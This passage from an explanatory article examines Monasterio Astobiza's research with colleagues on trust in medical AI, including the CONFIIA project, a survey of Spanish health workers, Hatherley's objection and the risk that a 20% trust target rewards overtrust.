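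One of the three main risks he names is opacity. Nobody can fully explain why a large model gave a particular answer, which is a problem for a hospital that has to justify a decision to a family. Another risk is bias in the training data, which may lead a model to give worse advice about some groups of patients. He recommends more diverse data, regular checks and retraining, and having people review what the model produces.

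The last is "moral deskilling", the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for losing the ability to reason about moral questions through lack of practice. Doctors who always ask a model what to do may become worse at noticing when its answer is wrong. To counter this, Astobiza proposes that models offer a range of views for professionals to criticise. He also suggests letting a model write the first draft of an ethical deliberation, but people often work out what the problem is by writing that draft themselves. A committee could reduce the risk by writing down its own view of a case before anyone reads the model's.

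## Trust in medical AI and the CONFIIA project

Most of Monasterio Astobiza's recent work on medicine concerns trust, a willingness to depend on someone or something whose failure could cause harm. He studies it with Marcos Alonso, of the Faculty of Medicine at the Complutense University of Madrid, and Ramón Ortega Lozano, a professor at a school of nursing and physiotherapy, according to Comillas' *EUEF study examines confidence in AI-supported medical decisions* (2025). They have published a research framework, a survey, a philosophical paper and a systematic review, *Trust and AI in healthcare* (Monasterio Astobiza, Alonso Fernández and Ortega Lozano, 2025).

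Their collaboration overlaps with AutAI, a 2023–2026 project on AI and human autonomy led by Francisco Lara and Blanca Rodríguez López. AutAI's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Autonomy* lists Alonso in the research team and Monasterio Astobiza in the wider work team, along with Mark Coeckelbergh and the Oxford-linked ethicist Julian Savulescu. The project's members study how recommender systems, social robots and virtual reality affect people's ability to make their own decisions, and they want to draw up ethical principles for designing these technologies. At its seminar in Granada in May 2024, Monasterio Astobiza, Ortega Lozano and Rafael Mestre presented work on investigating moral development with language models. Trust also matters for autonomy, because a patient who accepts whatever a program recommends has in effect handed over the decision.

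### A framework for studying trust

In *AI-mediated healthcare and trust*, Alonso, Astobiza and Ortega Lozano (2025) argue that trust in AI can be excessive or blind. They are responding to guidelines on AI, which often treat trust as a solution to most of the technology's problems. They favour "optimal trust", a term from earlier research for trust that is justified and neither too high nor too low. Alonso wrote most of the paper, while Monasterio Astobiza prepared the introduction and helped write the sample survey questions.

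From the literature they take a set of "constructs", concepts that researchers use to break trust into parts they can study. They sort these into three groups:

- "subjectual" constructs concern the person who trusts, such as motivation, past experience with AI and a general tendency to trust
- "objectual" constructs concern the system, such as its capacity, accuracy, reliability and robustness
- relational constructs concern the dealings between them, such as responsibility, accountability, the attribution of human qualities to the system, and the fit between its behaviour and the user's values.

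Earlier researchers had already divided trust in AI into human, technical and contextual parts, so the grouping is not very new. The paper puts more weight on the relation and adds seven factors specific to health care.

| Factor | Examples of what can vary | Related constructs |
|---|---|---|
| Function of the AI | diagnosis, prognosis, monitoring | capacity |
| Type of result | precise or imprecise, explainable or not | accuracy, reliability, robustness |
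| Type of illness | severe or mild, rare or common | ability to interpret the system |
| Type of treatment | surgical or not, new or traditional | explainability, responsibility, accountability |
| Professional's disposition | convinced or sceptical, experienced with AI or not | motivation, tendency to trust, past experience |
| Presentation of the AI | robot or chatbot, alone or alongside a person | human-like qualities, shared values |
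| Context | hospital or home, regulated or not | responsibility, reliability, shared values |

Some of these factors suggest hypotheses. Patients who trust a doctor's diagnoses rarely reject all her prognoses, but they might well trust an AI system's diagnoses and reject its prognoses. People might doubt a system's advice on a rare disease because it was built on data from few cases, though a severe illness might make them more willing to try it anyway. The list oddly treats the professional's disposition as a separate factor but not the patient's, although a frightened patient and a calm one may react very differently to the same advice.

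The framework leaves out control, transparency and security, which other researchers often connect with trust, because trust is defined as accepting some uncertainty, and someone who controls everything doesn't need to trust. The exclusion follows from that definition, but it makes the framework less useful in a hospital. Doctors may accept the uncertainty in a result because they know somebody can inspect the system when it goes wrong.

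To show how the framework could guide a survey, the authors wrote vignettes, or short invented cases. In one, an AI system recommends major surgery for Lisa, who has a severe heart condition. Her medical team has reservations about using AI in one version and fully supports it in the other. Respondents rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

This vignette is meant to evaluate the type of illness, the type of treatment and the professionals' disposition. But Lisa has the same illness and faces the same surgery in both versions, so comparing them can only show the effect of the team's attitude. Researchers could fix this by adding two versions in which her condition is mild. Suppose the team's support raised average trust from 2.5 to 3.5 in the severe case and from 3.4 to 3.6 in the mild one. This would show that the team's attitude matters more when the stakes are high. Testing every combination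 of all seven factors, with just two values for each, would take 2⁷ = 128 versions, so each respondent could see only a few.

Alonso and colleagues anticipate the objection that their vignettes mix factors. They reply that factors are also mixed in real life, and that comparisons across the full set of vignettes will help to separate them. Those comparisons can do so only if the set varies each factor independently. The wording also needs work, because respondents must report how confident they are on a scale from "not at all trustworthy" to "extremely trustworthy". A cardiologist could think the system excellent and still have little confidence in using it for Lisa, whose case is unusual.

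### An accurate but opaque classifier

The three returned to the theory in a paper for a Spanish philosophy journal's special issue of February 2026. In *IA y sanidad*, Alonso, Ortega Lozano and Astobiza (2026) argue that trust emerges when a person and a machine interact, within institutions that shape what each can do, and is not a property of either one. They also distinguish trustworthiness, which involves moral qualities such as honesty and benevolence, from dependability, which means working consistently. An AI system can be highly dependable without being trustworthy in the strict sense.

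Suppose a clinic uses a program that flags suspicious moles in photographs. The program is accurate, but nobody can tell why it flags one mole and clears another. A person's experience with the program makes a large difference to their trust in it. A dermatologist who has used it for two years may know that it does badly with blurred photographs, while a patient may know only that it flagged a mole.

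The system's accuracy figures need careful reading. If the program flags 95% of melanomas and correctly clears 90% of harmless moles, then among 1,000 moles, 20 of them melanomas, it will flag 19 melanomas and 98 harmless moles. Only about 16% of the flagged moles are cancerous, so a doctor who treated a flag as a diagnosis would be trusting the program far too much. Doctors can learn this from testing even though the program can't explain its results. An explanation would still help with an individual patient, for instance by showing that the program had flagged the mole because of a pen mark beside it.

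The program clears 883 moles, one of which is a melanoma. A dermatologist who looks at the cleared moles again may catch it, but nobody will if the clinic simply sends those patients home. The software therefore deserves more reliance in a clinic that rechecks the moles, even though its accuracy is the same in both. This is the best argument for the relational account.

The missed melanoma also raises the question of who is to blame. Neither the programmers nor the users fully control a system that learns from data, and the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the result a "responsibility gap". Alonso and colleagues respond that responsibility has changed form rather than disappeared. In their model, people and technical systems share action, decision and justification, but unequally.

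The system's share of the responsibility is unclear. The authors say that calling an AI "responsible" is deeply problematic, because it has no will and cannot understand the ethical consequences of what it does. So the program can contribute to the mistake, but only people can answer for it, and a workable version would have to say which people. The manufacturer might answer for the accuracy figures, the clinic for the decision not to recheck cleared moles, and the dermatologist for ignoring a patient who said that the mole had bled. The authors call for structures that allow a coherent division of this kind but don't propose one, and without it each party could blame the next.

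### Hatherley's objection

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley argued in 2020 that people can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it. According to Alonso and colleagues, he argues that trusting someone involves believing in their goodwill and proper motives, which a machine lacks. A patient can rely on the mole classifier much as she relies on a thermometer. Hatherley also argues that trust in people involves a moral responsibility that nobody can transfer to a machine, and that AI threatens doctors' authority as sources of medical knowledge.

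The relational account doesn't refute Hatherley. In 2025 its proponents wrote that trust is still possible when one side has no intentions, although it changes, but they conceded that talk of trust between humans and AI may be "an improper way of speaking". By 2026 they had accepted that an AI system cannot be trustworthy in the way a person can, which is most of what Hatherley's argument requires.

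Part of the disagreement is about the definition of trust. The patient can trust the classifier if trust is only a willingness to be vulnerable in the expectation of a benefit, but not if it requires belief in goodwill. Still, the choice of definition affects how people understand failure. A classifier that misses a melanoma harms the patient but doesn't betray her, whereas a clinic would betray her if it used the program to save money, knowing that it worked badly on skin like hers.

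The authors prefer the term "AI-mediated trust", which covers the second case well. They point out that AI can alter patients' trust in doctors, professionals' trust in each other and everyone's trust in the hospital. Hatherley could accept all of this, since these are relations between people or with institutions that people run. His worry about authority also remains, because if a dermatologist always follows the classifier, her patient has less reason to value her judgement, even if she is kind.

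Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López (2025) challenge him more directly in *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?*, a paper on care robots. They distinguish rational, motivational and personal or intimate trust, and argue that robots can be trustworthy at the rational level and in a "thin" motivational sense, but that people cannot have intimate relationships with them. Some care, especially for highly dependent people, requires that intimacy. They propose assessing trust in whole teams of humans and robots.

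This is more precise than a single verdict on whether people can trust machines. The mole classifier needs mainly rational trust, based on evidence that it works, while someone who washes and comforts a dying patient needs much more. The thin motivational level is the difficult part. Hatherley would presumably say that any motives there belong to the designers or the carers, in which case the robot is still only reliable. Judging the team avoids that dispute but doesn't answer his claim about the robot itself.

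### A survey of Spanish health workers

Monasterio Astobiza designed the group's first published survey and is its lead author. Astobiza, Ortega Lozano and Alonso recruited 165 health professionals and students in October and November 2024 for *Percepciones profesionales sobre confianza en inteligencia artificial médica en España* (2025). They used snowball sampling, in which participants pass the survey on to people they know. Participants rated their familiarity with AI and then responded to four vignettes on five-point Likert scales of agreement.

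In the vignettes, an AI system diagnoses a rare disease that several doctors had missed, monitors a chronically ill patient at home, gives advice on diet and exercise, or recommends a cancer treatment based on a tumour's genetics. The counts below are approximate and include students.

| Vignette | Medicine | Nursing |
|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | 43 agreed, 21 strongly agreed | 19 agreed, 18 strongly agreed |
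| Diet and exercise advice | 35 agreed, 12 neutral | 28 agreed, 4 neutral |
| Cancer treatment | 30 agreed, 26 neutral, 12 disagreed | 9 disagreed |

The text gives two sets of figures for the rare disease and does not make clear which belongs to the vignette. About 30 people in medicine agreed in one set, and more than 40 in the other.

Astobiza and colleagues report that trust was higher among people more familiar with AI, among younger participants and among doctors. They publish no regression coefficients, so the article doesn't show how large these effects were, although they put their analysis code in a public repository.

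The published figures also raise doubts about the difference between professions. The percentages for age, education and profession cannot come from 165 people, but they all fit 129. The authors excluded incomplete responses, which probably accounts for the other 36. On that basis, the sample had 77 people from medicine and 44 from nursing, and nearly the same share of each group accepted remote monitoring (about 83% and 84%). Doctors may have been more trusting once the authors allowed for age and familiarity, but the article doesn't show this.

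Participants were warier of the cancer recommendation than of monitoring. The authors attribute this to concerns about ethics and responsibility, but participants weren't asked why, and the two vignettes differ in illness, treatment and the AI's function. The rare-disease vignette also favours the AI by describing the disease as one that doctors had overlooked, which implies that the AI was right.

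The authors recommend training for each specialty, clear regulation, and involving patients from the design stage onwards. Training may well be worthwhile, but the link between familiarity and trust doesn't establish that training would increase trust, since people who already like AI probably use it more. The survey also doesn't show whether the more trusting participants were better at spotting a bad recommendation.

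### CONFIIA

CONFIIA, which Monasterio Astobiza co-leads, takes its name from the Spanish for "trust and new forms of integrating artificial intelligence". Spain's science ministry, the State Research Agency and the European Social Fund Plus fund the project, according to the Universidad de Granada. The survey of health workers lists the same grant as its funding. The project's team includes specialists in philosophy, psychology, medicine and engineering.

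The team plans to combine validated questionnaires with in-depth interviews of health workers and patients. Interviews can reveal reasons that a five-point scale doesn't capture, such as a nurse's memory of an alarm that failed. Because AI models change within months, the team also wants to keep collecting the views of professionals, patients and developers instead of relying on one survey.

To look for patterns in the answers, the researchers intend to use UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), a method that draws many-variable data as a map. It treats each respondent as a point whose coordinates are their answers, so a questionnaire with 30 questions produces points in 30 dimensions. The program finds each person's nearest neighbours, the people who answered most similarly, and gives each link a weight:

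weight = exp(−(d − ρ) / σ)

Here d is the distance to a given neighbour, ρ is the distance to the nearest one, and σ adjusts for how crowded that part of the data is. If ρ and σ are both 1, neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 have weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.05. UMAP then places everyone on a flat map, with strongly linked people close together and unlinked people apart.

The team expects to find people who trust AI blindly, cautious people who want clear explanations, and sceptics who have had bad experiences. A map could help to find such groups, but the user chooses how many neighbours the program considers, and a different choice may split one group or merge two. The distance between groups on the map also does not reliably measure how much they disagree. The researchers would need to check that the same groups appear under other settings and in a new sample.

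They then want to use demographic data to predict which group a person is likely to belong to, and to tailor training and information to that group. This fits poorly with the relational account. A nurse may welcome an AI monitor and reject an AI cancer plan, so a single label such as "sceptic" would hide the difference that matters most. Asking her would also be a better way to learn her views than inferring them from her age or profession.

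### The target of 20% more trust

The team plans to pilot its measures in Spanish clinical centres in 2027 and 2028 and aims to raise trust by at least 20%. On a five-point scale, that could mean an average rising from 3 to 3.6. But the team also warns against blind trust, and for people who already trust AI too much, success would mean a lower score.

Overtrust is a practical problem in medicine. The Spanish guidance *Orientaciones para profesionales sanitarios en el uso de la IA* warns that many health professionals' confidence in tools such as ChatGPT sometimes exceeds the tools' reliability. *Human and AI Trust* (2025) describes research in which people accustomed to AI trusted its recommendations too much, even after it had malfunctioned. If familiarity has this effect, a training programme could meet CONFIIA's target but make care worse.

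For example, suppose doctors review 100 AI recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Before training, they accept 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Afterwards, they accept 66 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Acceptance has risen by 20%, from 70 to 84, but correct decisions have fallen from 70 to 68, because the doctors now reject only 2 of the wrong recommendations instead of 10.

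A rise of 20% could still be a sensible goal for a well-tested tool that doctors ignore without good reason. As a general target, however, it conflicts with the "optimal trust" that Monasterio Astobiza and his co-authors defended in 2025. The pilots could avoid this conflict by testing people on both good and bad recommendations and measuring progress only by how much better they become at telling them apart.
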